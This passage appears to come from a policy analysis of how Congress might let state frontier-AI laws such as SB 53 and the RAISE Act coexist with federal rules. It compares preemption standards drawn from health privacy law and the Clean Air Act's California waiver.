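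A state might also require developers to publish detailed results of their tests for biological weapons risks, believing that openness makes companies careful. A developer could answer that the details would help someone build a weapon. Both sides would claim to be protecting the public, and a judge would have to decide which was right about the risk. Under a "more protective" standard, courts would therefore have to make much the same kind of judgment as under "undue burden," though the standard would start out more favorable to the states.

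Congress has assigned this decision in different ways. Under the federal health privacy rules, states may keep laws that are "more stringent", and the regulations list what counts, such as giving patients greater access to their own records. Courts then apply the list. This works fairly well because everyone agrees on whom the rules protect. A similar list for frontier AI could include shorter reporting deadlines, more frequent audits and higher penalties, and leave disputed cases for Congress to settle later.

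Trahan's office has cited the Clean Air Act as a model for sharing enforcement with the states. The act also covers how to compare state standards with federal ones. California decides for itself whether its car-emission standards, taken together, protect the public at least as well as the federal ones, and the Environmental Protection Agency must grant permission to enforce them unless it finds a specific reason to refuse. In practice, permission has depended on who is president. The agency withdrew California's permission to regulate greenhouse gases from cars in 2019 and restored it in 2022. An AI law that gave the Commerce Department a similar role would expose state rules to the same reversals, and developers train new models faster than carmakers redesign engines.

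Congress could also drop the comparison and let states add any requirement that a company can obey along with the federal one. Only direct contradictions would then go to court. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would pass that test, and both let the state accept an equally strict federal incident report in place of its own. But the state decides whether to accept it, so a company that wants certainty before filing a federal report would still have to ask officials in California and New York.
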